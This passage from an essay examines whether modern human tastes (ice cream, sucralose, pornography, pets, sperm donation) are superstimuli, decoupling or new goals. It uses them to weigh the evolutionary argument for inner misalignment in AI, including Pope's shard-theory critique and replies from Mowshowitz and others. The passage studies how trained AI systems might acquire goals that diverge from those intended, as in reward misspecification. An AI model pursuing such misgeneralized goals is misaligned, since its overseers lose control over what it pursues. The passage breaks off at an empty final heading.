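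For example, suppose that 20 out of 100 adults put their careers first and raise one child each, while the other 80 raise two each. (To keep the sums simple, each child has one parent.) Of the 180 children, 20 have a career-minded parent. If children learned their values only from their parents, the career-minded share would fall from 20% to about 11%. Now suppose that 40% of the children take their values from a teacher instead, and that half of the teachers are career-minded. The share in the next generation is then

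0.6 × 11% + 0.4 × 50% ≈ 27%

The value spreads even though the people who hold it have half as many children as everyone else. With these numbers, if only about 23% of the children learned from teachers, the value would hold steady.

People also copy prestigious people on subjects outside their expertise. Robin Hanson's blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes an account of an experiment in which subjects were as likely to adopt the opinions of an expert on the Ming dynasty as those of an expert on activism. Copying successful people makes sense when the copier cannot tell which habits made them successful, but the copier also picks up some useless or harmful ones.

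The link between status and small families is a weak point in the theory. Most of these models assume that high-status people have fewer children, but don't explain why they started to. In the Swedish records, men with higher incomes had more children. Collins also notes in *Maladaptive ideas* that being a professional does not in itself limit reproductive success.

Lesley Newson and others proposed another theory, the kin influence hypothesis, in 2005. Relatives have a genetic interest in one another's children, so they may give one another slightly more encouragement to have children than friends do. Modern people talk mostly to non-relatives, so they receive a little less of this encouragement. Over several generations, the difference could add up to a large change in what a society considers normal.

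Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006), in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, tested the first step with 379 women. Each woman read one of 16 stories in which a childless woman asks an older woman, either her mother or a friend, whether she should have a baby. Participants wrote the older woman's reply and then gave their own opinion.

When raising the child would be difficult because the younger woman's husband was dying, participants who had played the mother were less likely to favour pregnancy than those who had played the friend, with odds about 0.29 times as high. When raising a child would be easy, playing the mother roughly doubled the odds, but this difference could be due to chance. The role also made no reliable difference to the women's written replies. This is a problem for the hypothesis, which is about what people tell one another, not what they privately think.

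The second step has better support. Colleran (2020), in *Market integration reduces kin density in women's ego-networks in rural Poland*, asked 1,995 women in 22 farming communities to name up to five people they could talk to about important personal matters. In communities one standard deviation more dependent on wages and markets, the odds of kinship ties within a woman's network were 13% lower, although the networks were no smaller. Colleran did not test whether women with fewer relatives around them had different values. Small families may also be a cause of the lower kin density rather than a result of it, because they produce fewer relatives. *Network Effects of Demographic Transition* gives the example of a population with five children per woman, where an average person has four siblings.

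Evidence is mixed on how much other people affect the size of family someone wants. *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* reports that fertility falls faster where the average level of education is higher, whatever a woman's own characteristics. The likely reason is that less educated women mix with more educated ones. But *A data-driven approach shows that individuals' characteristics are more important than their networks in predicting fertility preferences* finds that people's own traits predict the family size they want better than their social networks do.

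Even if Richerson, Boyd and Newson are right, a value that spreads through culture need not be a new end. Someone who copies a famous surgeon's ambition may be seeking status in a new way, and someone who decides on a small family may be giving more weight to comfort. The stronger argument for new ends is that people absorb their society's norms so thoroughly that they come to want what the norms require. For instance, many people in Western countries know that others would disapprove of eating a dog, but they also find the thought disgusting themselves.

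### When people stop wanting what their genes need

Sterelny uses these ideas to explain why human wants may once have matched fitness better than they do now. Economists often model people as maximizing utility, or getting as much as possible of whatever they prefer, while human behavioural ecologists model them as maximizing fitness. The ecologists' models have worked well for foragers and traditional farmers but have rarely been useful for large modern societies.

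A mother among the !Kung foragers plans to have well-fed and well-behaved children, not as many surviving grandchildren as possible, but raising such children helps her have more surviving grandchildren. Sterelny thinks two processes kept people's goals in line with fitness in small societies. Children learned most of their values from their parents and their parents' close associates, so a value that left people with few surviving children was passed on to few people. Groups with harmful customs also tended to lose out to other groups, though Sterelny acknowledges that biologists still dispute how much this mattered in human evolution.

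Large societies weaken both processes. Children learn from teachers, friends and strangers as well as parents. There are also fewer separate societies competing, and the people within each are more varied. Individual learning cannot make up for this, because it corrects beliefs much better than values. A hunter who is wrong about where the deer are comes home hungry and can learn from the mistake. Someone who achieves a goal that lowers her fitness sees no mistake to learn from, because she got what she wanted. Sterelny concludes that "utility is decoupled from fitness", although people remain good at getting what they want.

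Sterelny's argument explains how goals could drift without anyone noticing, but he offers the decline in inherited values as a hypothesis and does not measure it. The Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, including the Amish, fit his account. They live in fairly closed communities and have kept large families in a country where most people have small ones. But their religion also favours large families, so their isolation may not be the only reason.

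The philosopher Don Ross disagrees with Sterelny about the long run, because he expects selection to eventually remove values that reduce fitness. The models in which large families become common again support Ross, provided that children resemble their parents closely enough. Sterelny's argument also doesn't establish that people have new ends. What people want can diverge from what would increase their fitness just because they weigh old desires differently.

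### Revising one's own desires

People can also change what they want on purpose. Sterelny notes that humans, unlike other primates, have desires about their desires. A person can crave chocolate and wish that she didn't. That wish can sometimes stop her from acting on the craving, and a change of habit can eventually change the craving itself. Sterelny gave up sugar in tea and coffee for his health, and no longer wants sweetened drinks.

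His new taste still serves an old end, because he wanted to stay healthy. Moral vegetarians, who give up meat because they believe eating animals is wrong, are a more interesting case. Sterelny reports, following the psychologist Marc Hauser, that many of them find this hard at first but later find the prospect of eating meat disgusting. The psychologist Keith Stanovich makes this sort of reflection central to his account of rationality, arguing that people can examine the goals their genes and culture have given them and reject those that don't serve their own interests.

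But reflection has to start from something. Someone who concludes that animals matter may begin with ordinary sympathy for a suffering creature and then notice that she has no good reason to limit it to people. If so, she has applied an old concern consistently. Again, whether the result counts as a new end depends on how we describe it.

### Broad and narrow descriptions

Almost any pursuit looks old if we describe it broadly enough, and new if we describe it narrowly.

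| Pursuit | Broad description | Narrow description |
|---|---|---|
| Computer games | Feeling competent | Finishing one particular game |
| Eradicating smallpox | Protecting people from harm | Eliminating one virus everywhere |
| Pure mathematics | Satisfying curiosity | Proving a theorem about prime numbers |
| Moral vegetarianism | Sparing others from suffering | Preventing the slaughter of pigs |

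Sotala uses descriptions like those in the middle column when he says that modern people still have their ancestors' desires. These categories are so broad that it is hard to imagine a human activity that would prove him wrong.

Allport made the same complaint about the psychology of his day. McDougall attributed a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac, an old philanthropist's kindness and a mother's care to a single parental instinct. Other psychologists proposed widely differing lists of basic motives, which Allport took as a sign that human motives are too varied for any such list. Sterelny describes a similar danger in economics, where a model that can attribute any preference to people explains nothing.

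Narrow descriptions are no better. If a goal is new whenever its object is new, then wanting a particular flavour of crisps is a new goal. A useful description has to predict what a person would do if circumstances changed, including what they would accept as a substitute. Suppose a man plays an online game every evening but happily switches to football when his friends do. "Being with friends" then describes his goal better than "playing the game". If he instead keeps playing alone after his friends have left, "being with friends" is too broad.

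The same reasoning suggests how to test whether an end is new. Researchers can check whether people keep pursuing it once they have satisfied the older drive, or when they know the pursuit will not satisfy that drive. They can also offer something else that satisfies the drive equally well, or correct any false beliefs behind the pursuit. If people still pursue the end after all this, it is probably not just a means to the older one. The evidence can never be conclusive, because a drive that nobody thought to test could still be behind the pursuit.

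### Celibacy, mathematics and concern for strangers and animals

Religious celibacy is the most obvious departure from fitness, but a weak example of a new end. Few monks value celibacy for itself. They give up sex and marriage to serve God, win salvation or belong to a religious order. If a monk would marry after losing his faith, celibacy was a means. A monk who expects an eternal reward is also acting on a belief about his own future welfare, and the desire to fare well is not new. Celibacy does illustrate Richerson and Boyd's point about culture, since a childless priest can teach his ideals to a whole parish. Devotion to God might be a new end, but this is doubtful because it closely resembles love and loyalty towards a powerful person.

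Pure mathematics is a better candidate, because some people pursue it at the expense of most other things they might want. Allport makes a similar point about Louis Pasteur, who for long periods forgot about food, sleep, health and family while absorbed in his research. The mathematician Grigori Perelman refused the Fields Medal in 2006 and, in 2010, a million-dollar prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture, so he evidently did not want money or public honours. But curiosity could still explain both men's behaviour, and both Sotala and Gao would attribute mathematics to the desire to understand things, which foragers also had. That explanation fits a mathematician who would be just as happy studying beetles, but one who would find beetles no substitute may have acquired a more specific goal of the kind Allport described.

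People help distant strangers who cannot repay them, and researchers disagree about why. In economists' experimental games, many players cooperate even when they have nothing to gain from a good reputation. The economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles conclude that people care about others' welfare for its own sake. Don Ross and the economist Ken Binmore offer another explanation, which Sterelny discusses at length. They argue that people usually benefit from cooperating in ordinary life because they deal repeatedly with others who know them. Players then bring the habit of cooperating into the laboratory, where it no longer benefits them.

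If Ross and Binmore are right, generosity in these games is more like a bird's response to a misleading cue than a new goal. But it is hard to explain every charitable donation this way. A donor who thinks carefully about where her money will do most good, then gives it anonymously to people she will never meet, knows she will get nothing back. She may still be acting on an old sympathy that used to extend only to people nearby. One could test this by offering her the chance to help a grateful neighbour instead. If she refuses because the money would save more lives abroad, she cares about something more general than helping the people in front of her. In Sotala's story about the disease, this wider concern is also the part he thought ancient listeners might question.

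Concern for animals is a larger departure from our evolutionary past, because most people who ever lived ate animals. Some of this concern may be a response to cues. People may want to protect a seal pup because it has large eyes and a round face, the same features that make them like stuffed toys. That explanation works less well for someone who worries about fish or shrimp. If her concern grows when she reads evidence that shrimp feel pain, and shrinks when she reads evidence that they don't, she is responding to reasons, not to how shrimp look. Status could explain her behaviour if she has joined a movement whose members admire one another for their compassion. But if she leaves the movement, loses touch with everyone in it, and still avoids shrimp when she eats alone, neither cues nor status will explain much. Sotala could still call her motive compassion, and Allport could call it a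 new motive, but they would have no reason to expect different behaviour from her.

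## How can the three be told apart in a mixed case such as ice cream?

Ice cream looks a little like all three kinds of departure because it is richer than most wild foods, supplies sugar and fat to people who rarely lack either, and is frozen and creamy, unlike anything our distant ancestors ate. Writers on AI usually call it a superstimulus. Whether they are right depends on what people like about it and what would happen if the food or the eater's circumstances changed.

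### Four tests

This reference proposes four tests of its own for cases like this. Each changes one thing that appears in the definitions.

1. Vary the intensity of the cue and see whether preference follows it.
2. Restore the missing outcome and see whether the failure disappears.
3. Tell the agent that the outcome is missing and see whether it stops.
4. Offer the outcome directly, without the cue, and see whether the agent wants it.

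A superstimulus by definition draws a stronger response than the natural cue, so the intensity test checks whether preference keeps rising as the cue passes the natural range, as it does for a bird that climbs onto a giant egg. The tester has to know where that range ends. Foragers presumably preferred ripe fruit to unripe, so a preference for the sweeter of two ordinary fruits isn't evidence of a superstimulus.

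The restoration test comes from the definition of decoupling, in which an unaltered cue stops bringing its former outcome. If the outcome returns, the same behaviour should raise fitness again without any change in the animal. Penguins that swim to cold water would benefit again if the sardines came back. But an outcome can also be missing when the cue is exaggerated. If mayfly eggs could hatch on asphalt, the harm would end even though the attraction stayed just as strong. The restoration test therefore detects a missing outcome, and the intensity test is needed to show whether the cue has changed too.

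One way to rule out error is to tell the agent that the outcome is missing. A person who carries on anyway wants the cue or something else that comes with it, or cannot stop. Researchers can't tell a penguin that the outcome is missing, but they can let an animal find out for itself.

The direct offer tests whether an organism wants an outcome by presenting it without the proxy. By the definition of a proxy, an organism that wants only the proxy should have no interest in the outcome alone. The tester has to specify which outcome is on offer, because there is usually a chain of them, such as calories, then survival, then children. A hungry man may gladly accept calories in any form and have no wish for descendants.

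The intensity and restoration tests sort cases into kinds, while the other two tests concern what the agent is pursuing. We may therefore be able to answer one of these questions about a case but not the other. None of the tests can identify a novel goal directly; they can at most rule out the alternatives.

### The dispute over honey and fat

Yudkowsky used to explain the appeal of ice cream by what it contains. On his account, foragers had honey and gazelles but nothing that combined as much sugar, salt and fat as ice cream. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this was clearly false, because anyone with honey and animal fat can pour one over the other. Honey is about 82% sugar, and the commenter treated animal fat as 100% fat with a trace of salt. With these figures, the mixtures compare with ice cream as follows.

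| Food | Sugar | Fat | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ice cream | 20% | 10% | 0.08% |
| Ice cream adjusted until people liked it best | 15% | 15% | not given |
| Half honey, half animal fat | 41% | 50% | 0.075% |
| 30% honey, 70% animal fat | 25% | 70% | 0.105% |

The equal mixture has more than twice as much sugar as typical ice cream and five times as much fat. It has slightly less salt, but the mixture with more fat exceeds ice cream in all three. Some foragers could also have added salt from natural deposits or sea water.

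This shows that the ingredients existed, which is enough to refute the claim as Yudkowsky made it. But people may seldom have eaten them together, in which case the mixture would have had little influence on the evolution of taste. The arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out the weaker claim that foragers rarely ate so much sugar and fat in one mouthful.

Yudkowsky conceded the point and offered a revised version, which he thought was more meaningful but harder to explain to a general audience. In it, people came to prefer a food that did not exist in the ancestral environment. This food somewhat resembles things that were once scarce, but it is not reliably linked with micronutrients as ancestral foods were. Its appeal also depends on details with no obvious counterpart in the human past, such as being cold rather than melted. Yudkowsky concluded that the food that comes closest to maxing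 out human taste buds was "almost impossible to have called in advance by any simple means".

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents this as a story about aliens who know which nutrients human taste buds evolved to detect. They predict that people will want raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they do not predict ice cream. The commenter who had objected to the original example later accepted some of the blame for this one.

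Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) describes a blogger trying the dish. The blogger bought rendered fat, to avoid parasites, and served it with honey and flaky salt at Inkhaven, a gathering of bloggers. It tasted like the fat on a steak, but stronger and smoother. About ten people came, and six filled in a survey. All six rated the snack at least 7 out of 10. Two preferred it to ice cream, three preferred ice cream, and one gave both a 10. In the full scores, which the blogger published later, both foods average 8.5.

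Six bloggers who volunteered to eat bear fat are not a representative sample, as Signore Galilei acknowledges. They were also comparing a novelty made with expensive honey to their memory of ice cream. Yudkowsky guessed that some of them were determined to prove him wrong or had never liked ice cream much, and he pointed out that the snack is not a popular supermarket treat. Another commenter suggested setting up two public stalls where everyone could taste both foods and then choose a full helping of one. That would be a much better experiment, and the commenter was extremely confident that ice cream would win.

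### Could the aliens have done better?

Much of the discussion after the tasting was about what the aliens were supposed to predict. In a comment under the post, Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi read Yudkowsky as saying that the aliens could reasonably think people might like the dish, and would be wrong only in expecting it to become a major treat. Signore Galilei drew the same distinction. Knowing that people enjoy a food when somebody hands it to them is not enough to predict which foods they will mass-produce.

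Several commenters thought the aliens could have worked out more than the story allows. Bears are dangerous, breed slowly and eat meat, so farming them would be very expensive. Cows eat grass and give milk for years without being killed, and plants yield far more sugar than bees do. Someone who knew all this might well predict sweetened cream, although predicting that people would freeze it would take another step.

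Supply cannot be the whole explanation, since pork and beef fat are cheap and shops do not sell tubs of either with honey. One commenter proposed that the difference is digestion. A large helping of pure fat makes many people feel sick, but the fat in cream comes in small droplets dispersed in water, and people can eat more of it comfortably. Others replied that such explanations are easy to produce once one knows the answer, and one of them asked for a similar prediction about some other product of evolution that the predictor did not already know about. The reply was that the exercise is artificial, because a person who wants to know how they would react to eating bear fat can try some.

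Another objection was that the example could run in the opposite direction from the argument from evolution. In that argument, a weak agent behaves roughly as expected, and its stranger preferences emerge when it gains the power to satisfy them. But if people really liked bear fat best and ate ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, greater power would lead them to the food that the aliens predicted. The commenter who noticed this still accepted the argument, on the grounds that people who could design any food they liked and alter their own taste buds would probably not stop at bear fat. That may be so, but it is a guess about future food, and the popularity of ice cream does not support it.

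### Ice cream under the tests

The tasters at Inkhaven liked ice cream about as much as a mixture with far more sugar and fat. If ice cream were a superstimulus simply because of its sugar and fat, they should have strongly preferred the mixture. The commenter's figures are also evidence against that explanation, since the ice cream people liked best had less sugar than the typical kind, though more fat.

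Controlled research has had similar results. Drewnowski and Greenwood (1983), in *Cream and sugar*, had volunteers rate mixtures of milk, cream and sugar. Liking rose and then fell as the sugar increased, but kept rising with the fat. Sugar is therefore like the width of the rods that Ross-Smith showed to gull chicks, which pecked most at rods of intermediate width. Honey is much sweeter than the mixtures the volunteers liked best, so their preferred sweetness was well within the range that foragers knew.

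The combination of fat and carbohydrate is a more promising candidate for an exaggerated cue. In *Supra-additive effects of combining fat and carbohydrate on food reward*, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018) let people bid for snacks. Participants bid more for foods containing both than for foods containing only one, even though the foods were matched for calories and for how much people said they liked them. Few wild foods are rich in both. Milk is an exception, and all human infants used to drink it, but it is much less sweet and much less fatty than ice cream. The result makes it plausible that ice cream exaggerates a cue, but it does not establish that ice cream is a superstimulus, because participants could have learned to value such foods from a lifetime of eating them.

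Melted ice cream tastes much sweeter than frozen ice cream, yet hardly anyone lets it melt to get the strongest possible sweetness. The commenter who raised this suspects that people evolved to reject food that tastes too sweet. Cooling would then weaken the taste enough that people don't reject it, while just as much sugar reached the blood. If that is right, ice cream appeals to people partly because it *reduces* a cue. Another commenter thought that coldness might merely distract people from the sweetness. An experimenter could test the two explanations by adding sugar to the frozen version until it tasted as sweet as the melted one. The suspected rejection should then return, but a liking for cold itself should remain.

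The restoration test gives different results for different outcomes. The immediate outcome of eating something sweet and fatty is a supply of energy, which ice cream provides, so there is nothing to restore. At 4 calories per gram of sugar and 9 per gram of fat, 100 grams of typical ice cream has 170 calories from sugar and fat. (The equal mixture of honey and fat has 614.) Yudkowsky's revised version mentions micronutrients, but a manufacturer could add vitamins and the ice cream would still make people fat.

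Ice cream also involves decoupling if we consider the link between calories and fitness. Extra calories helped foragers survive hard seasons, but they have lost much of that value in rich countries, where food is plentiful and most people no longer face such seasons. In a famine, a craving for ice cream would be useful again. It is also unclear how large the failure is, because ice cream can damage a person's health without much affecting how many children that person has, especially if the damage comes late in life.

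Telling people that they don't need the calories in ice cream has little effect. Most of them already know, so they are not making the kind of mistake a beetle might make when it takes a bottle for a mate. Many wish they ate less ice cream, and for them the attraction persists despite a goal they hold on reflection.

The direct offer would be energy with no taste or texture, for instance through a feeding tube. Probably no one would accept this in place of dessert, except perhaps a starving person. But bodies do respond to energy that arrives without a taste. *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (de Araujo et al., 2008) reports that mice lacking a protein needed to taste sweetness still came to prefer sugar water to plain water, presumably because they detected its calories after swallowing it. If people work similarly, calories are part of what makes food rewarding and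 not just a distant consequence of liking sweet things. Someone eating ice cream then gets much of what the reward system responds to.

The revised example is therefore a superstimulus at most in a weak sense. It might exaggerate the combination of fat and sugar, but its cold and texture do not exaggerate anything foragers are known to have sought. Those features do not make it a new goal either. People who find the ice cream shop closed will often be content with a milkshake or a slice of cake, which suggests that their goal was a pleasant treat. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* gives a different account, in which evolution could not have selected against a taste for a food that did not yet exist.

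Yudkowsky's revision emphasizes unpredictability, which is not a fourth kind of departure, because how hard a preference is to predict depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knew only that people enjoy sex and find children expensive could have predicted that contraceptives would sell, yet contraception reduces the number of descendants people have. The preference for ice cream being cold would have been far harder to foresee, and it matters little to anybody's fitness. An example can therefore be excellent evidence that trained preferences are hard to predict while providing almost no evidence about whether they oppose the standard that shaped them.

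### Sucralose

Sucralose is easier to classify. It removes the calories from a drink but leaves the cue, sweetness, at its familiar strength, so the drink is not a superstimulus. Sucralose is about 600 times as sweet as sugar by weight, but manufacturers use correspondingly little of it, and a diet drink tastes roughly as sweet as the ordinary version. People would not like the drink better if it were hundreds of times sweeter.

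Replacing the sucralose with sugar restores the calories. That would remove the whole failure for a forager short of food, but a dieter would complain, because she chose the drink to avoid calories. She already knows the drink lacks them and keeps drinking it, and she would also refuse the calories if someone offered them in a tasteless powder. Her responses are the opposite of what one would expect from a penguin, although both are cases of decoupling.

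The dieter's choice is less clearly a failure, because she has plenty of food and a drink without calories may do her more good than one with them. Decoupling lowers fitness only if the outcome it removes would still have increased fitness.

Mice respond differently to the missing calories. In *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, Tan and colleagues (2020) gave mice a choice between sugar water and water with acesulfame K, another calorie-free sweetener. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. In effect, they had learned that the sweetener came without the outcome, and they stopped accepting the cue alone. De Araujo's mice could not taste sweetness and still learned to choose sugar. Together, these experiments come close to running the third and fourth tests on an animal, and they suggest that mice seek more than a sweet taste.

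The mouse results complicate the use of sucralose in the argument from evolution. The example implies that selection produced a simple love of sweetness, which technology can satisfy with a calorie-free substitute, but the results suggest that the body also detects what it has been fed. They don't show that dieters are mistaken about what they want. Dieters usually get enough energy from the rest of their food, so they can enjoy the taste alone without going short, and they have reasons for preferring it that mice don't have.

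### Pornography

When Yudkowsky gave up the ice cream example, he said the original argument still worked for men scrolling through pornography. His reasons were that such flat images did not exist in the ancestral environment and that they exploit the Coolidge effect, in which a male that has lost interest in one partner becomes aroused again by a new one.

The intensity test needs a measurable feature of the cue, and the Coolidge effect provides one, the rate at which new potential partners appear. A forager might have met one a few times a year, while a man with a phone can see dozens in ten minutes. If his interest keeps returning as the images change, and returns faster when they change faster, his response is following the cue well beyond its former range. In other respects a picture is weaker than the natural cue, because it has no smell or warmth and doesn't respond to the viewer,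 so it is uncertain whether he would choose it over a willing partner in the same room.

Pornography also lacks the outcome that sexual arousal used to bring, except in fertility clinics, which often provide erotic material to men giving a sperm sample. The images and the man's response are the same as at home, but in the clinic they can lead to a child. This shows that the missing outcome accounts for much of the failure. The clinic example doesn't cover any effect on the man's search for a partner, and pornography would still reduce his number of descendants if it replaced that search.

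Viewers of pornography already know that a picture cannot conceive, so telling them changes nothing, although some would like to stop, as with food. Most would not regard a child conceived in a laboratory as a substitute for what they were looking for. Pornography combines an exaggerated cue with the absence of conception, and it fits the usual description of a superstimulus better than ice cream does.

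### Pets

Many people feel tenderly towards puppies and kittens, whose large eyes and round faces resemble those of human infants. One explanation is that these features trigger a desire to care for babies, which is then misdirected at animals. Breeders have strengthened the resemblance in some dogs, such as pugs, which keep a flat face and prominent eyes all their lives. The popularity of these breeds suggests that at least some buyers prefer animals with more babylike faces. But an exaggerated baby face cannot explain why people also keep greyhounds, tortoises and snakes.

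The other tests are harder to apply because it isn't clear which outcome is missing. If a dog takes the place of a child, the missing outcome is a descendant, but if the owner wants company or a guard for the house, the dog provides it and nothing is missing. Dogs have lived with people for many thousands of years, and those that helped with hunting may have raised their owners' fitness.

Owners know that a dog isn't a baby, so they are not mistaken. The direct offer would be a child without a dog. Plenty of families with children also keep dogs and would not give up the dog just because they have children, so for them the dog is evidently more than a substitute. A couple who chose a dog because they could not have children might respond differently to that offer, so "pets" probably covers several kinds of case.

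### Sperm donation as a direct offer

In the other examples, the direct offer is an outcome such as calories. Sperm donation, which few men take up, offers something very close to fitness itself. It also lacks nearly all the cues that normally accompany reproduction, such as sex, a partner and a child to hold.

Refusing to donate sperm counts as evidence only if the offer is a good one, and real clinics attach conditions. They screen applicants and turn many away. In the United Kingdom, clinics may use one donor's sperm for no more than ten families, and the children can learn the donor's identity when they grow up. Some men may worry about being identified, or about how the children will be treated. A cleaner test would offer a healthy man a hundred children in good homes, with payment for his time and no later contact.

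It seems very likely that most men would still decline, or would accept for the money. Some would object that having a hundred unknown children would make them uneasy, which suggests that they want something other than just to spread their genes. A few prolific donors may want descendants for their own sake. The test concerns individuals, so different people may give different answers.

### The cases compared

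A question mark in the table means that the entry is a judgement without direct evidence. The penguins appear for comparison.

| Case | Does preference follow a stronger cue? | Does restoring the outcome end the failure? | Does the agent carry on when told? | Does the agent want the outcome without the cue? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in empty water | Cue unchanged | Yes | No (?) | Yes (?) | Decoupling |
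| Ice cream | For fat, yes; for sugar, only up to a point | Calories are present; their value would return in a famine | Yes | Rarely (?) | Weak superstimulus (?), with some decoupling |
| Sucralose, chosen by a dieter | Cue at ordinary strength | It restores the calories, but she doesn't want them | Yes | No | Decoupling |
| Pornography | For variety, yes (?) | Largely, as in a clinic | Yes | Rarely (?) | Superstimulus and decoupling |
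| Pets | For infant features, yes (?) | Unclear what is missing | Yes | Not as a replacement (?) | Uncertain |
| Sperm donation | No cue to vary | Outcome is present | Not applicable | Few men do | A direct offer of fitness |

The penguins and the dieter are the two clearest cases of decoupling, but they differ in both of the columns about what the agent wants. So we can't tell from the kind of departure whether an agent has been misled or is getting what it wants.

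Ice cream is the most famous example, but its classification is among the least certain. A fairly cheap experiment would make it more certain. Researchers could prepare samples that vary sugar, fat and temperature separately, add a mixture of honey and animal fat, and serve them all to people who did not know the experiment's purpose. People who grew up without ice cream would be the most useful tasters, because their preferences could not come from having eaten it as children.

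## Is a modern human trained in one world and used in another, or trained anew?

The argument from evolution treats humanity as a single trained system that moved from a world of foraging to one of supermarkets and clinics. Quintin Pope thinks this is wrong because hardly anyone alive today grew up as a forager. In his view, each person learns what to want during their own life, from the food, people and ideas around them, so a taste for ice cream comes from eating ice cream and is no stranger than a forager's taste for honey.

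The podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed Pope, then a PhD student at Oregon State University, as a leading researcher in shard theory, which studies how people form values over a lifetime and what that implies for AI. If he is right, many familiar examples fail the fourth condition for inner misalignment, because new training explains them.

### Two training runs

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope explains the taste for ice cream roughly as follows.

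1. Ancestors who ate more sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children.
2. Selection therefore favoured brains with circuits that produce a reward when their owner eats such food.
3. A modern person eats ice cream, and those circuits fire.
4. The reward makes the person more likely to seek out ice cream again, and in time we call this a preference.
5. Companies can charge for food that people want again, so they develop foods that produce a stronger reward.

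Selection acts only in the first two steps, and the preference for ice cream doesn't appear until the fourth. That step is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats whatever brought a reward. Pope therefore thinks nothing has gone wrong with the person's learning.

Pope divides any learner into three layers. A genome sets up a person's learning process, as training code does for an AI system. The connections between neurons store what the person has learned, as an AI system's weights do. Neural activity then applies this knowledge to the current situation. Selection changes the genome, but children don't inherit what their parents learned and have to learn it again. Pope allows that the genome directly controls a few things, such as the heartbeat and perhaps the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, but he thinks it influences values mostly through the reward circuits.

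Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, illustrates how little control selection has over what a brain learns. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genome once. Selection also cannot intervene when someone starts to learn a habit that lowers their fitness. Two updates a second is a guess, but the argument holds as long as the total is very large.

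Let V(g, E) be the values that a person with genome g acquires by growing up in environment E. We ignore the small genetic differences between foragers and modern people.

| Person | Values | Lives in | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager | V(g, old) | Old environment | A system in its training environment |
| Forager who moves to a city as an adult | V(g, old) | New environment | A trained system in new conditions |
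| Modern city-dweller | V(g, new) | New environment | A fresh system with new training data |

People who worry about inner misalignment want to know what happens when a trained system enters a new environment, as when a forager moves to the city. The usual examples instead compare foragers with people who grew up in the modern world, who are different learners with different experiences. Pope argues that two such learners will usually differ more than a single learner changes when it moves, so the comparison makes trained systems look less stable than they are.

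He also argues that selection had no real chance of making people want fitness itself. Selection works only on differences between individuals, and no ancestral human had the concept of fitness, so none could want it slightly more than their neighbours did. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when one can only shape the fuselage before takeoff and doesn't know where the airport is. An AI system, by contrast, will presumably have a concept of human values during training. The lack of a concept of fitness explains why people don't pursue fitness as such, but selection could have produced much closer proxies without that concept. A strong desire for as many grandchildren as possible, for example, requires only the idea of a grandchild.

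### Whose failure is it?

Several readers replied that Pope had picked the wrong failure. The ice cream example is about humans departing from what evolution selected for, and nobody claims that the eater learned badly. As an example of bad learning, one commenter described a child who has learned to like licking cold things and so might lick a metal pole on a freezing day. The pole gives no reward, whereas ice cream does. If anything has failed with ice cream, it is the reward circuits, which respond to food the person doesn't need.

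Pope answers that evolution's failure to shape those circuits doesn't matter much for AI, because developers, unlike evolution, can choose the training data and decide which actions to reward. He takes the lesson of ice cream to be "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He adds that this isn't easy, since developers often use reward functions that are themselves trained, and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

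His critics see that difficulty as the whole problem. One of them agreed that a system is not inner misaligned if it does what it is rewarded for, but expected developers to reward the wrong things because a simple reward is easier to set up than a correct one. Ice cream would then be an example of reward misspecification.

Another critic argued that once a system leaves its curated training data and keeps learning in the world, its developers are in evolution's position, because they chose the reward mechanism but can't choose every reward it produces. A third commenter suggested avoiding this by not letting systems learn in the world at all. Developers could instead record the events a system failed to predict, build them into a simulator and retrain the system there in batches. That would keep the rewards under the developers' control, though they would still have to recognize bad actions.

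One could also reject Pope's comparison altogether by likening a large language model's long training phase to evolutionary history and its reading of a prompt to a human lifetime, as one commenter did. Modern humans would then be an old system in new conditions after all. But a lifetime is much more like training in that it permanently changes a person's brain and supplies nearly everything an adult knows, while reading a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged.

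### Mowshowitz's response

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts more of Pope's description but draws a gloomier conclusion. He writes in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that if each human is a fresh version of the system, the system's goals depend heavily on the details of its training. Developers will keep training more capable systems with new data and techniques, and he asks why this should reassure anyone.

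Pope found the reply baffling because he doesn't see where else a system's goals could come from. Programmers influence those goals only through the data and methods they choose, so anyone who fully knew the data and methods would learn nothing more about the goals by studying the programmers.

I think the two are answering different questions.

 

Pope's argument is about whether one system keeps its goals when its surroundings change, and comparing foragers with modern people provides little evidence about that. The comparison better fits Mowshowitz's question of whether the next system will have the same goals as the last one, because modern people and foragers are also successive versions that learned from different data. Mowshowitz later acknowledged that he had partly confused the learning process with the mind it produces, but said he still didn't find the parallel encouraging.

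Mowshowitz and Pope also disagree about whether human history is evidence about AI at all. Mowshowitz argues that if people had turned out to consciously pursue their genetic fitness, it would be crazy not to change our expectations about AI. He concludes that the fact that they don't must be some evidence in the other direction. Pope replies that a world where people did so is close to impossible, so we learn almost nothing from not living in it.

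Suppose someone gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that training usually instils the intended goal and that it usually doesn't, and thinks people would fail to pursue fitness with a probability of 97% under the first and 99% under the second. By Bayes's rule, observing the failure raises the probability of the second hypothesis to only about 50.5%. If the 97% were 50% instead, it would rise to about 66%. Mowshowitz is right that the observation is evidence for the second hypothesis, but it is very weak evidence if selection had as little chance of making people pursue fitness as Pope believes.

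### Byrnes's absent designer

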